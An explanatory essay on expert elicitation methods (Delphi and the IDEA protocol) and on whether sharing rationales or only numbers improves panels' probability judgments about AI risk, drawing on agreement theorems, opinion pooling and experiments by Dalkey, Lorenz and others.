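# Do Exchanged Reasons or Exchanged Numbers Improve Expert Judgments about AI Risk?

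## How does an elicitation in rounds work, and how can learning be told from conformity?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, and the uncertainty around them, from people who know a subject. The nuclear power industry and doctors planning trials for very rare diseases rely on it because they lack the data to calculate the numbers they need. More recently, researchers have asked panels of experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe within some period, or for the date when an AI system will have a defined capability.

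Experts' answers to questions about AI risk can differ widely, and organisers often ask the questions twice. A round is one pass in which every panel member answers the same questions. Suppose a panel of twelve has finished its first round, with probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century ranging from 0.1% to 40%. The organiser must decide what to show the panel before the second round. She can show nothing and ask again. She can send numeric feedback, which is the panel's median, its range or a histogram, without reasons. Or she can add the rationales, which are the experts' written reasons for their estimates. She could also cancel the second round and report the independent average, which is the mean or median of estimates the experts made without any contact with each other. This takes the least work, so an exchange of any sort is worthwhile only if it improves on the independent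 average.

### The Delphi method

The first formal procedure of this kind came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a classified project of the late 1940s. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used it to ask seven experts which American industries the Soviet Union should bomb, and how many atomic bombs it would need to cut munitions output by a given amount. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, by the German news site heise online. Dalkey and Helmer published an account of the exercise about ten years later, in *An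 Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

The seven experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and interviewers asked them to explain their answers after the first and third. Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process* that the highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest on the first questionnaire and about three times the lowest on the last. The estimates converged even though, she adds, the experts chose quite distinct targets for the bombs, with only the steel industry common to all of them. Nobody has been able to check whether the final estimates were accurate.

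Brown also describes a full Delphi, using the world's population in the year 2000 as her example. In the first round, each expert writes down an estimate and rates his own competence on the question. The organisers send back the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the experts may revise their estimates, and they state their reasons. In the third, they receive the new median and range with a summary of the arguments for high figures (medical advances) and low ones (better birth control), and they criticise the arguments they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they receive the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of these final estimates is the panel's answer.

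Khodyakov and colleagues, in the RAND manual, list four features of the method: anonymity, iteration, feedback and a statistical summary. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, counts three, because he treats iteration and controlled feedback as one. He meant anonymity to reduce the influence of dominant people, since the person who talks most in a meeting sways the result, and how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Feedback through an organiser was meant to cut out talk that serves private or group interests. The statistical summary was meant to ease the pressure to agree, since a median can be taken even when the panel disagrees, and every member's opinion goes into it.

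The manual states a rather different premise, that asking experts the same question several times and letting them see each other's answers will help to develop consensus. Many users of the method, above all in medicine, do want consensus, because a clinical guideline that half the specialists reject is of little use. A forecast, however, is meant to be accurate. Dalkey wrote of his own experiments that convergence would be less than desirable if it moved the panel away from the right answer, and that is the relevant standard for a probability of catastrophe.

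In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) point out that feedback in a Delphi study may consist of the median alone or may include the panel's confidence and justifications. Two studies called "Delphi" can therefore differ in whether experts see each other's reasons, which is what matters to the organiser of the AI panel.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a newer procedure that lets the experts talk to each other. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains it for general use. Each expert first answers alone. For a quantity, the expert gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, as in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study from natural resource management. An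 analyst then plots everyone's answers side by side without names. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for doctors who run rare-disease trials, recommends leaving out the names so that seniority and reputation do not influence how participants read the plots.

A facilitator next leads a discussion of the plots, in person, by video or in writing over several days. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analyst averages these second answers. The experts don't have to agree on a figure. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI and national security that used the protocol with 33 participants, sought agreement only on the meaning of technical terms and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI increases the risk from cyberattacks, and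 class it as a modified Delphi.

The IDEA protocol's use of numbers is close to that of a two-round Delphi, but experts exchange reasons differently. A Delphi organiser collects, condenses and forwards the reasons, whereas in IDEA experts can ask each other to explain theirs. The discussion also brings back some of what Dalkey wanted to exclude, because participants can recognise a confident voice even when the plots carry no names.

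### Two reasons to move

An expert who changes an estimate after seeing other people's may have learnt something. A colleague's rationale may mention a test result she had missed, or she may see that eleven informed people expect a milestone years earlier than she does, which gives her reason to suspect that she has made a mistake. Social psychologists call this informational influence. She may instead have changed her estimate to avoid standing out or seeming stubborn. This is normative influence, and it leads to conformity, which means moving towards others' answers because they are others' answers and not because of new information.

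Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s come close to a pure case of conformity. As Bolger and colleagues describe them, people judged a stimulus in turn, and all but one were confederates of the experimenter who gave an obviously wrong answer. The real participant could see the stimulus as well as anybody, so the others had no knowledge to pass on. Learning and conformity can't be separated so cleanly in expert panels, where both may influence the same person at once on the same question.

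Anonymity weakens the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it, because panel members who see the median can still see how far they are from it. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi in which the organisers invite respondents outside the interquartile range to defend their answers or re-evaluate them. Respondents can avoid the work of writing a defence by moving their answers just inside the range. Khodyakov and colleagues warn of a similar problem in long studies, where dissenters may change their answers just to get the process over with. They call this forced consensus.

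A narrower spread in the second round is weak evidence of either learning or conformity, because both produce it. The spread can also narrow when experts think again without any feedback, as happened in a control group at RAND that Brown mentions. Studies also lose some experts over further rounds, and if those who leave hold unusual views, the range shrinks although nobody has changed an opinion. A wider spread doesn't rule out learning either, since two experts can take the same argument equally seriously and end up further apart because it bears differently on what each already believed.

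Agreement looks like a sign of truth because people who reach similar answers separately may well be responding to the same facts. In Dalkey's experiments, the average error on a question rose with the spread of the first answers. But once feedback had brought the answers closer together, the error at any given spread was larger than it had been for first answers. Cooke (2025) goes further in *Wisdom or Madness*, concluding from a body of expert judgments with known outcomes that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs.

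### The panel's error and its members' errors

An exchange can affect both individual accuracy, which is how close the typical panel member's estimate is to the truth, and group accuracy, which is how close the panel's combined estimate is. Group accuracy matters to a government that commissions a panel and uses only the combined estimate, while individual accuracy matters when a member returns to advise her own ministry. The two can move in opposite directions, and a short piece of algebra shows how.

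Write each expert's error as the sum of two parts: the error of the panel's mean, and the expert's own distance from that mean. Square this sum and average it over the panel. The cross term vanishes, because distances from a mean add up to zero, and after rearranging one has

squared error of the group mean = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Since it is never negative, the mean of a panel cannot do worse than its members do on average. This holds for any set of numbers, whether or not they come from experts. The identity does not hold for the median, which Delphi studies usually report, but Dalkey notes a comparable guarantee: the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the panel.

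In a hypothetical panel, three experts forecast how many months will pass before an AI system reaches some milestone. They answer 10, 20 and 60, and the system reaches it after 20. Their mean is 30, so the group's squared error is 100. The table shows three possible second rounds for this panel.

| Estimates | Mean | Group squared error | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
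| First round: 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 100 | 567 | 467 |
| All move halfway to the mean: 20, 25, 45 | 30 | 100 | 217 | 117 |
| Only the highest moves, to 30: 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| The lower two move to 30, the highest to 45: 30, 30, 45 | 35 | 225 | 275 | 50 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the members' average error falls by more than half, but the panel's estimate stays at 30. An organiser could have got the same estimate by averaging the first-round answers. In the last row, the members are again much more accurate than at the start and the spread is the smallest in the table, but the panel's estimate has become worse.

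Applying the identity to both rounds and subtracting shows that the change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) bases its analysis on this equation. Exchange usually makes people's answers more alike, and variance fell in 90% of the 2,236 trials that the paper re-analysed. Individual error therefore falls even when group error rises, as long as the rise is smaller than the drop in variance. If experts become more accurate after seeing each other's answers, that is close to what the arithmetic would lead one to expect, and is no evidence that the panel's combined answer improved.

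In the third row, only the expert who was badly wrong moved, and the group error fell to zero. This fits what Delphi researchers call the theory of errors, the idea that exchange helps the group when those who are wrong move most. In an early model of this kind, Dalkey divided a panel into "holdouts", who keep their first answer, and "swingers", who change it. If the holdouts are closer to the truth than the swingers, and the swingers move towards the mean of the whole panel, the panel's mean must improve. He also saw that convergence alone cannot improve the panel's answer, because if every member moved to the median, they would all agree but the median would stay the same.

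Pilgrim and Becker treat the same mechanism as a matter of influence. In their model a revised estimate is a weighted average of the first-round estimates, so the panel's new mean is one too, and each person's weight in it is that person's influence. In the third row the expert at 60 has adopted the panel's mean of 30 while the other two ignored her. The new mean then gives weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 to the original answers, where the old one gave a third to each. Their formula for the shift of the mean is

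shift ÷ first-round standard deviation = (inequality of influence) × (correlation between influence and first-round error),

where the error keeps its sign, plus for too high and minus for too low, and the inequality is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Here that comes to 0.47 × −0.98, or −0.46. The standard deviation was 21.6 months, and the mean duly falls by 10. If all have equal influence the first factor is zero and the mean stays put, as when everyone moved halfway. In an exchange of numbers alone the only source of unequal influence is stubbornness, so everything depends on whether the stubborn are right.

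Moving toward the group can also make estimates worse. Suppose that the milestone had arrived after 60 months and the three experts had behaved as in the third row. The lone dissenter would have been right but given way to the others. The group's squared error would rise from 900 to 1,600, and the members' average error would rise too. The estimates, and so their movement and narrower spread, are the same in both cases, and only the arrival date differs. Numeric feedback shows an expert how far she is from the others, but not how far she is from the answer. The reason to compare the two kinds of feedback is to find out whether rationales help her tell these distances apart.

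### What an experiment has to contain

An experiment on exchange therefore needs questions with known answers, or forecasts that will resolve soon enough to score. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the identity applies, so the score of the panel's mean probability equals the members' average score minus the variance of their probabilities.

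Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. One can have this and still be of little help, for instance by answering every question about rain with the yearly frequency of rainy days. To judge it takes many resolved forecasts. (Pilgrim and Becker use the same word for the correlation between accuracy and influence, which is something else.)

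The experiment also needs a group that answers twice and receives nothing in between, because people can change their estimates just by thinking again, and without this group those changes would be attributed to the feedback. To help the organiser choose what to share, one group must see only numbers and another must see numbers and rationales. The researchers have to score both the individual members and the panel as a whole, and compare the results with the average of the independent first-round estimates.

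A person who begins with the right answer can only stay or get worse, so a very easy set of questions will make exchange look useless. Bolger and colleagues therefore advise using many questions of varied difficulty. Anyone whose first answer on a question happens to be unusually good will also tend to do less well the second time by chance, which can make exchange seem to harm the best judges. Pilgrim and Becker avoid this problem by rating each person's skill on all the other questions. A sound experiment also needs many people, because members of a panel influence each other and so each panel counts as only one observation. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a proper comparison of five-person with nine-person panels would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. Most Delphi experiments have been far smaller.

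Even a well-designed experiment cannot show why panel members change their answers. Someone who yields to a median that happens to be good becomes more accurate without having understood anything. The data can show how far people move, and Dalkey compared each shift with the answer's distance from the panel's median and from the truth. If, among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth move more, then something besides the median is influencing them. He found that both distances mattered in his student panels, but the pull of the median was much stronger.

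This test cannot be used for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the true value to measure distance from. Dalkey got around a similar difficulty by using almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. His students did not know the answers but had enough background to attempt them. He thought such questions share many features with expert opinion, but granted that it was an open question whether results with them carry over to other material.

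## What can a number convey to another expert, and what needs a reason?

An expert who learns that a colleague puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% learns something about the colleague's evidence, even if the colleague never mentions it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much evidence people can share by exchanging probabilities. They study idealised reasoners, who draw every possible inference from a number, so their results set an upper limit on how much numeric feedback could help a real panel.

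### How perfect reasoners come to agree

Aumann (1976, *Agreeing to Disagree*) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Having the same prior means that they would give the same probability if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Two people who tell each other their numbers and trust each other have common knowledge of those numbers. The theorem also assumes that both reason perfectly and that each can count on the other to do so.

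The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between the two people. Given only this common knowledge, the first person might hold any of several bodies of evidence, but each must lead her to the same number, say 30%, or her number would not be common knowledge. Averaging over these possibilities gives 30%, so the common knowledge alone supports 30%. By the same argument, it supports the second person's number. It can support only one number, so the two are the same.

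Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, described how people get to this point. Two people take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If there are finitely many things each might know, they eventually agree. In a small example adapted from Aumann, the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D, and the question is how probable it is that the state is A or D. It is in fact A. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the first pair (A or B) or the second (C or D), so she says 1/2. Ben can tell only whether the state is D, and since it isn't, he says 1/3. Ann learns nothing new from his answer and repeats 1/2. Ben can now rule out C, because if the state had been C, Ann would have used his answer to rule out D and said 0. He therefore moves to 1/2.

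Ann helped Ben by saying the same number twice. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat conflicting numbers for any number of steps before they suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), shows that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could have come from two perfect reasoners. The one exception is a sequence in which someone claims certainty and the other does not agree at once. In one of the paper's examples, both people say 25% twice and then both say 75%. A record of a panel's estimates in each round therefore can't show whether the panel reasoned well.

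Two experts can also reach agreement with little communication. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) recounts Scott Aaronson's 2005 proof that the length of the conversation depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. Each only needs to say whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard only the conversation.

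In discussing what his theorem meant for real people, Aumann named the Delphi method as a practical way to reach agreement on probabilities. He wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ. He also acknowledged that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors. Disagreements about AI that persist after a long debate may come from different priors or from such suspicions.

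Real people may also fail to infer a colleague's evidence from his number. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the web forum LessWrong points out that a perfect reasoner asks what her colleague must have seen to believe what he believes, rather than compromising on a middle figure. A human who tries this soon gets stuck, because she can't work out what a colleague's move to 70% implies about his evidence.

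### Three panels

In a passage that Econlib reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". What such a summary leaves out depends on how the evidence is spread among the experts on the panel.

Suppose three experts share a prior of 10% for some event, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each runs a separate test and gets a result that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises each expert's odds to 3 to 9, so all three report 25%. The tests are independent in the sense that, for someone who knew whether the event would happen, one test's result would give no information about the others. Together, the three results multiply the prior odds by 27, to 27 to 9, so the correct probability given all the evidence is 75%.

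Nobody has to disclose a test result to reach that figure. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derived a formula that needs only the numbers. For experts who agree on the prior, one can write it as

pooled odds = prior odds × (first expert's odds ÷ prior odds) × (second expert's odds ÷ prior odds) × …

Dividing each expert's odds by the prior odds gives the strength of her private evidence. With a prior of 10% and three reports of 25%, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 3, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75%. The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior had been 25%, the experts would have learnt nothing from their tests, and the combined estimate would be 25%. If it had been 50%, all three tests would have counted against the event, and the same reports would combine to about 4%.

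Now suppose that the three experts share the prior of 10% but read the same paper instead of running separate tests. They again report 25%, and this time 25% is right, because there is only one piece of evidence. Applying the formula would count that evidence three times and give 75%. If two of the experts had read the paper and the third had run her own test, the right answer would be 50%. The first-round estimates are identical in all these panels, but the experts' written reasons would show which of them relied on the same paper.

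When nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps, a perfect reasoner has to compromise between the possibilities. The LessWrong review gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each puts the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves to about 94%. The right answer is 90% if they saw the same flip and 99% if they saw different ones, and they could find out by telling each other which flip they saw.

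In the third panel, each of two experts sees her own random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits match. For example, one expert might know which of two security holes an attacker's AI tool can exploit, and the other might know which of the two a company has left open. Each says 50%, whatever she has seen. The numbers are common knowledge from the start, so neither expert has a reason to change hers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use a version with two coins and call the result a false consensus. If either expert tells the other what she saw, the other knows for certain whether the event will happen.

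| What the experts know | First-round estimates | Average | Answer from all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 75% |
| One paper, read by two, and one independent test | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 50% |
| One paper, read by all three | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One random bit each | 50%, 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% |

In each of these panels, all three experts give the same estimate, so the organiser of a Delphi study might well stop there. Members who move towards the average of the others' estimates would not move at all, which would be right only when all three had read the same paper.

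Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call failures like the last case rare. They found that, with probability 1, the exchange leads the two people in a single step to the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly, because different evidence nearly always leads to slightly different numbers. If a 1 is a little more common than a 0, an expert who sees a 1 will say 51% and one who sees a 0 will say 49%, so others can infer the bit from either figure. This works only if people report exact probabilities and others can work out the evidence behind them. Experts who round to the nearest 5% will say 50% whichever bit they see.

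A number also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example of Aumann's, two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads on its next toss, and at first consider every bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, says 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Suppose the person who saw one head has a colleague who says 1/3. If the colleague has seen only one tail, both should move to 1/2. If he has seen 100 tosses with 33 heads, the pooled estimate is 34%, so the person who saw one head should move nearly all the way to the colleague's estimate.

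Experts could convey some of this missing information with more numbers. The lower and upper bounds they give under the IDEA protocol give an idea of how much evidence each expert has. Dietrich proposes that each expert submit two probabilities, one based on the information everybody shares and one based on everything she knows. The others can then see how her private evidence changed her probability. But to give the first probability, she must know what the others know, and to find that out, the experts have to discuss the evidence.

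How much the experts' information overlaps also affects what the organiser should do with their final estimates. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that if the members of a panel have the same information and all give 90%, the panel should give 90%. If each member reached 90% from a much lower prior on private evidence, the panel's figure should be higher than 90%, but an average of their estimates would still be 90%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an average with fixed weights on two or more different forecasts is under-confident, meaning too close to the middle. Dietrich and List add that people may come to have the same information by discussing it, so an average makes more sense after a thorough exchange of reasons than before one.

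### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition that would exclude cases like the two random bits. They call an estimate accurate if it is close to what the two experts would say after pooling all their evidence. Such an estimate may still be far from the truth if the pooled evidence is misleading.

Their condition is that the experts' evidence consists of substitutes, so that additional information has diminishing returns. Learning what Alice knows must improve a forecast less if one already knows what Bob knows. This must hold at every stage of a conversation, including after each has revealed part of what they know. Two readers of the same paper are an extreme case, because the second reader adds nothing. The random bits violate the condition, because learning one bit alone doesn't improve the forecast, while learning it when one already knows the other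 reduces the squared error from 1/4 to zero.

Frongillo and colleagues proved that, under this condition, any conversation that brings two perfect reasoners close to agreement also brings them close to the pooled answer. Kong and Schoenebeck independently proved a similar result for any number of people whose evidence is independent given the outcome, as it is for the three experts with separate tests. They argued that when everyone roughly agrees, no single person's remaining private information is worth much to the group. If the pieces of information are substitutes, all of them together are worth at most the sum of these small amounts. That limit doesn't hold for complements such as the two bits, which are worth nothing separately but together determine the outcome.

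The three experts with separate tests, who all said 25% when the answer was 75%, do not contradict this, because the theorems don't count matching numbers on one question as agreement. Frongillo and colleagues average the gap between two experts' estimates over everything the experts might have seen. Experts with separate tests will often get conflicting results, so before they talk they are not in agreement on average. Kong and Schoenebeck count a group as agreed only when its members' private information would add little to what they have already said, and after one round of 25%s a perfect reasoner would still change their estimate. A panel therefore doesn't meet either theorem's condition just because its first-round estimates happen to be close.

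The guarantee is also loose. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, Frongillo and colleagues show that the average squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10 times the cube root of ε. To guarantee a typical distance of ten percentage points, the experts' estimates would typically have to be within about 0.006 percentage points of each other. The real distance may be far smaller, but the bound is too weak to certify that a panel's estimates are close to the pooled answer. If the evidence only nearly satisfies the theorem's condition, the theorem still gives a bound, which grows by the size of the violation.

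Squared error is a poor measure of agreement about catastrophes. Frongillo and colleagues note that estimates of one in ten billion and one in a hundred are close by that measure, although the experts clearly disagree. They therefore extend their results to other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects large ratios between small probabilities.

Nobody has measured whether experts on AI risk hold substitutes or complements. Two specialists who follow the same benchmark results probably hold substitutes. A specialist in what AI systems can do and a specialist in how well hospitals or power grids resist attack may hold complements, because each one's knowledge matters more when combined with the other's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also cautions that the theorem holds for one "particular notion" of substitutes.

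### What reasons lose or distort

In all three panels, the experts did better by stating their reasons, because the reasons were true and the listener understood them. Panel members can't count on a reason being true or on the listener understanding it.

Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in *Explanations*, tested how hearing other people's reasons affects decisions. Participants solved 15 financial decision tasks and recorded their reasoning, which gave over 6,900 explanations. Other participants saw one person's choice before making their own, and some also heard that person's explanation. Hearing explanations improved accuracy somewhat on average. It helped right answers spread but did not stop wrong ones from spreading. The speakers earned more if their listeners answered correctly, so they had no motive to mislead. Explanations from a panel member defending her own forecast might help listeners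 less.

Reasons can also be interpretations of facts that everybody already has. *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups* proposes that people adopt whichever interpretation in their circle best explains the data, given what they believed before. In many networks in this theory, exchanging interpretations leaves people closer to their priors than they were after seeing the data alone. If this is right, a panel could discuss a surprising AI result and end up less influenced by it than before the discussion.

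The overlap in the second panel helps only if people discount for it. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that several reports had drawn from one primary source as in one that rested on independent sources. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* found, in two experiments on a mock social media site, that people gave repeated and independent claims similar weight when they had seen only a few, but gave the independent ones more weight as the number grew. An expert panel usually has only a handful of rationales on any question, so its members may also give repeated and independent ones similar weight. An organiser could spare them the work of discounting by merging the duplicates and reporting that three experts relied on one paper.

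Organisers who condense rationales may also drop information about how reliable they are. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and were paid to pass it on faithfully in a voice message. The forecasts differed in level (whether they predicted a rise or a fall) and in reliability (how certain and well-founded they sounded). Other participants heard either the original or the retelling. The retellings lost 34% of the information about level and 91% of that about reliability. People who heard the originals changed their beliefs about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard the retellings changed them about equally after both.

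The speakers remembered how reliable the forecast was, since they could say so when asked, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. An on-screen reminder to mention both level and reliability closed the gap. The result also held when the original forecast stated its confidence as a percentage, so using a number did not by itself ensure that speakers passed the information on. These were spoken retellings by members of the public, whereas an organiser who summarises written rationales has more time and the text in front of her. She could still easily avoid the risk by sending each expert's own bounds with the summary.

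### What experiments should find

If panel members reason from numbers as the theory describes, their estimates should sometimes move outside the range of the first round, as they do when the three experts with separate tests go from 25% to 75%. People who only average the estimates never will move outside that range. Numeric feedback can still help a panel of averagers in the way the theory of errors describes, unless they all start with the same number.

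Rationales should add most when panel members have different evidence, especially if the pieces are more informative together, and little when everyone knows the same facts. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have few private facts to exchange, so a null result from almanac questions like this one is weak evidence about a panel of specialists. If a wrong argument is more appealing than the right one, exchanging rationales could lead to worse judgments than exchanging numbers alone.

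An experiment could also separate learning from conformity more directly than Dalkey's distances did. Researchers could show two groups the same estimates, telling one group that the estimates rest on separate evidence and the other that they all rest on one report. If participants are learning, the first group should move further toward the estimates than the second, whereas if they are conforming, both groups should move equally far. The groups would also move equally far if participants couldn't tell dependent sources from independent ones, so the researchers would have to check that participants understood the difference.

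## What happens when people see only each other's numbers?

Most experiments on numeric feedback are simpler. People answer a question, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The experimenter then compares both rounds of answers with the correct answer.

### Dalkey's almanac questions

The first large series of experiments took place at RAND in 1968. Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions in groups of 11 to 30, usually 20 questions per session. Before the second round, the students saw the median and quartiles of the first-round answers. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, and second answers were much closer together.

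The panel's answer, which was the median, improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median moved, it improved about 64% of the time. None of the 11 groups got worse on more questions than it improved on. Dalkey still called the improvement "not particularly impressive", and it was much smaller than the narrowing of the spread.

The students might have done as well by thinking again without seeing the statistics. To test this, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time before they saw any statistics, one after a day and the other after half an hour. The table shows on how many of the 20 questions each group's median improved, stayed the same or got worse.

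| Group | From round 1 to round 2 | From round 2 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw statistics before both later rounds | 8 better, 7 same, 5 worse | 5 better, 11 same, 4 worse |
| Waited a day, saw statistics only before round 3 | 9 better, 2 same, 9 worse | 6 better, 8 same, 6 worse |
| Waited half an hour, saw statistics only before round 3 | 4 better, 9 same, 7 worse | 9 better, 6 same, 5 worse |

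Thinking again did not help, since the two groups without statistics improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. When the three groups first saw statistics, they improved on 23 questions and got worse on 16. This difference favours feedback, but chance could easily produce it. Dalkey wrote that the groups without feedback "showed definite improvement" once they received it, but only the group that waited half an hour did.

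The gains came partly from the pattern that Dalkey's model of holdouts and swingers assumes. Students who kept their answers had been more accurate to begin with, and across the sessions the less accurate students changed their answers more often. But movement towards the mean cannot explain why the number of cases in which the whole panel beat its own holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. Dalkey inferred that the students knew more than they had put into their first answers, and that seeing the statistics somehow brought it out.

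Feedback helped most on the questions the group had got badly wrong. When the first median was already close to the truth, the second was on average further away. In one session the students also learnt the true answer after each question. Their first answers improved as they went on, and by the later questions the statistics no longer improved the group's answer. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) reports a statistically significant gain in accuracy from adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, so the earlier students had probably been short of information.

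Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the Delphi experiments of the following decades. Delphi panels were more accurate than statistical groups (their term for independent averages) in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 80. Most laboratory panels received only statistics, so the tally is largely evidence about numeric feedback. But it ignores the size of the gains, and a dozen gains as small as Dalkey's would produce the same tally. An editorial note published with the review, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, adds that validation studies are few and often fail to describe the relevant conditions.

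### False medians

Researchers can also invent the feedback, so that it contains no information. In *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) asked a class of 21 transport planning students to rate the importance of nine goals for a new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they replaced the true distribution of ratings for the goal of keeping costs low with a made-up one that had a very different mean.

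In the next round, several people moved towards the false mean. The net change on this goal was 38% of the panel, compared with less than 30% on any other goal. Before the third round the class saw its real second-round ratings, and most of the shift disappeared, although the ratings stayed slightly lower for the rest of the study. The researchers thought people felt free to return to their original position because they now saw a group closer to it.

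This was one goal in one class, and a rating of importance has no true value to compare it with. The result also doesn't show that people were conforming. They believed the figures were real, so they may have been trying to learn from what they took to be their colleagues' honest opinion. The experiment does show that people have little protection against a bad number when they see no reasons. An honest median that was badly wrong would presumably have moved them just as far.

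However, the same class also showed signs of conformity. People who moved to the most common rating tended to report afterwards that they had learnt little from the feedback. Scheibe and her colleagues worried that anonymity might make it easier for participants to give in only on paper, and that they would later return to their original views.

Mulgrave and Ducanis, in the same 1975 volume, followed 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, through three rounds. The most dogmatic students changed their answers more than the least dogmatic, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In both groups, over half of the answers outside the interquartile range changed in the second round, compared with less than a third of those inside it. This was true even of questions about what American values ought to be, on which the researchers counted every student as fully expert.

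Dalkey noticed that far more students than he expected moved their answers exactly to the nearest quartile, the edge of the range. Most of them did not have to defend an outlying answer in writing, so avoiding that work cannot have been their only motive.

### The dispute over Lorenz

Critics of exchange most often cite a much later experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich, a technical university, and divided them into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and answered each one five times in a row.

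On two of the questions, the students saw nothing about the others' answers before answering again. On two others they saw the group's mean, and on the last two they saw every member's previous answers. They sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk. They earned money for any answer within 40% of the truth and more for closer answers, but nothing for agreeing with the others.

Many guesses were low and a few were enormous, so Lorenz and colleagues analysed their logarithms. On this scale the group's answer is the geometric mean, which is distorted by huge guesses much less than the arithmetic mean is. When students saw other people's answers, the spread of guesses fell sharply but the group's error did not fall significantly. These students also became more confident in their own answers than students who had seen no one else's.

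The paper's third result concerns how close the truth is to the middle of a group's 12 answers. A group scores 6 if six answers are below the truth and six above, 2 if the truth is between the second-lowest and third-lowest answers, and 0 if all 12 are on the same side of it. Groups that saw other people's answers scored about one point lower. This follows from the first result, because answers that bunch together around a wrong value leave the truth near the edge of the range or outside it. The lower score matters most to outsiders who treat the spread of a panel's answers as a measure of uncertainty. A minister who reads that 12 experts put a risk between 2% and 4% will not plan for 10%, although the range of their answers may have included 10% before they saw each other's figures.

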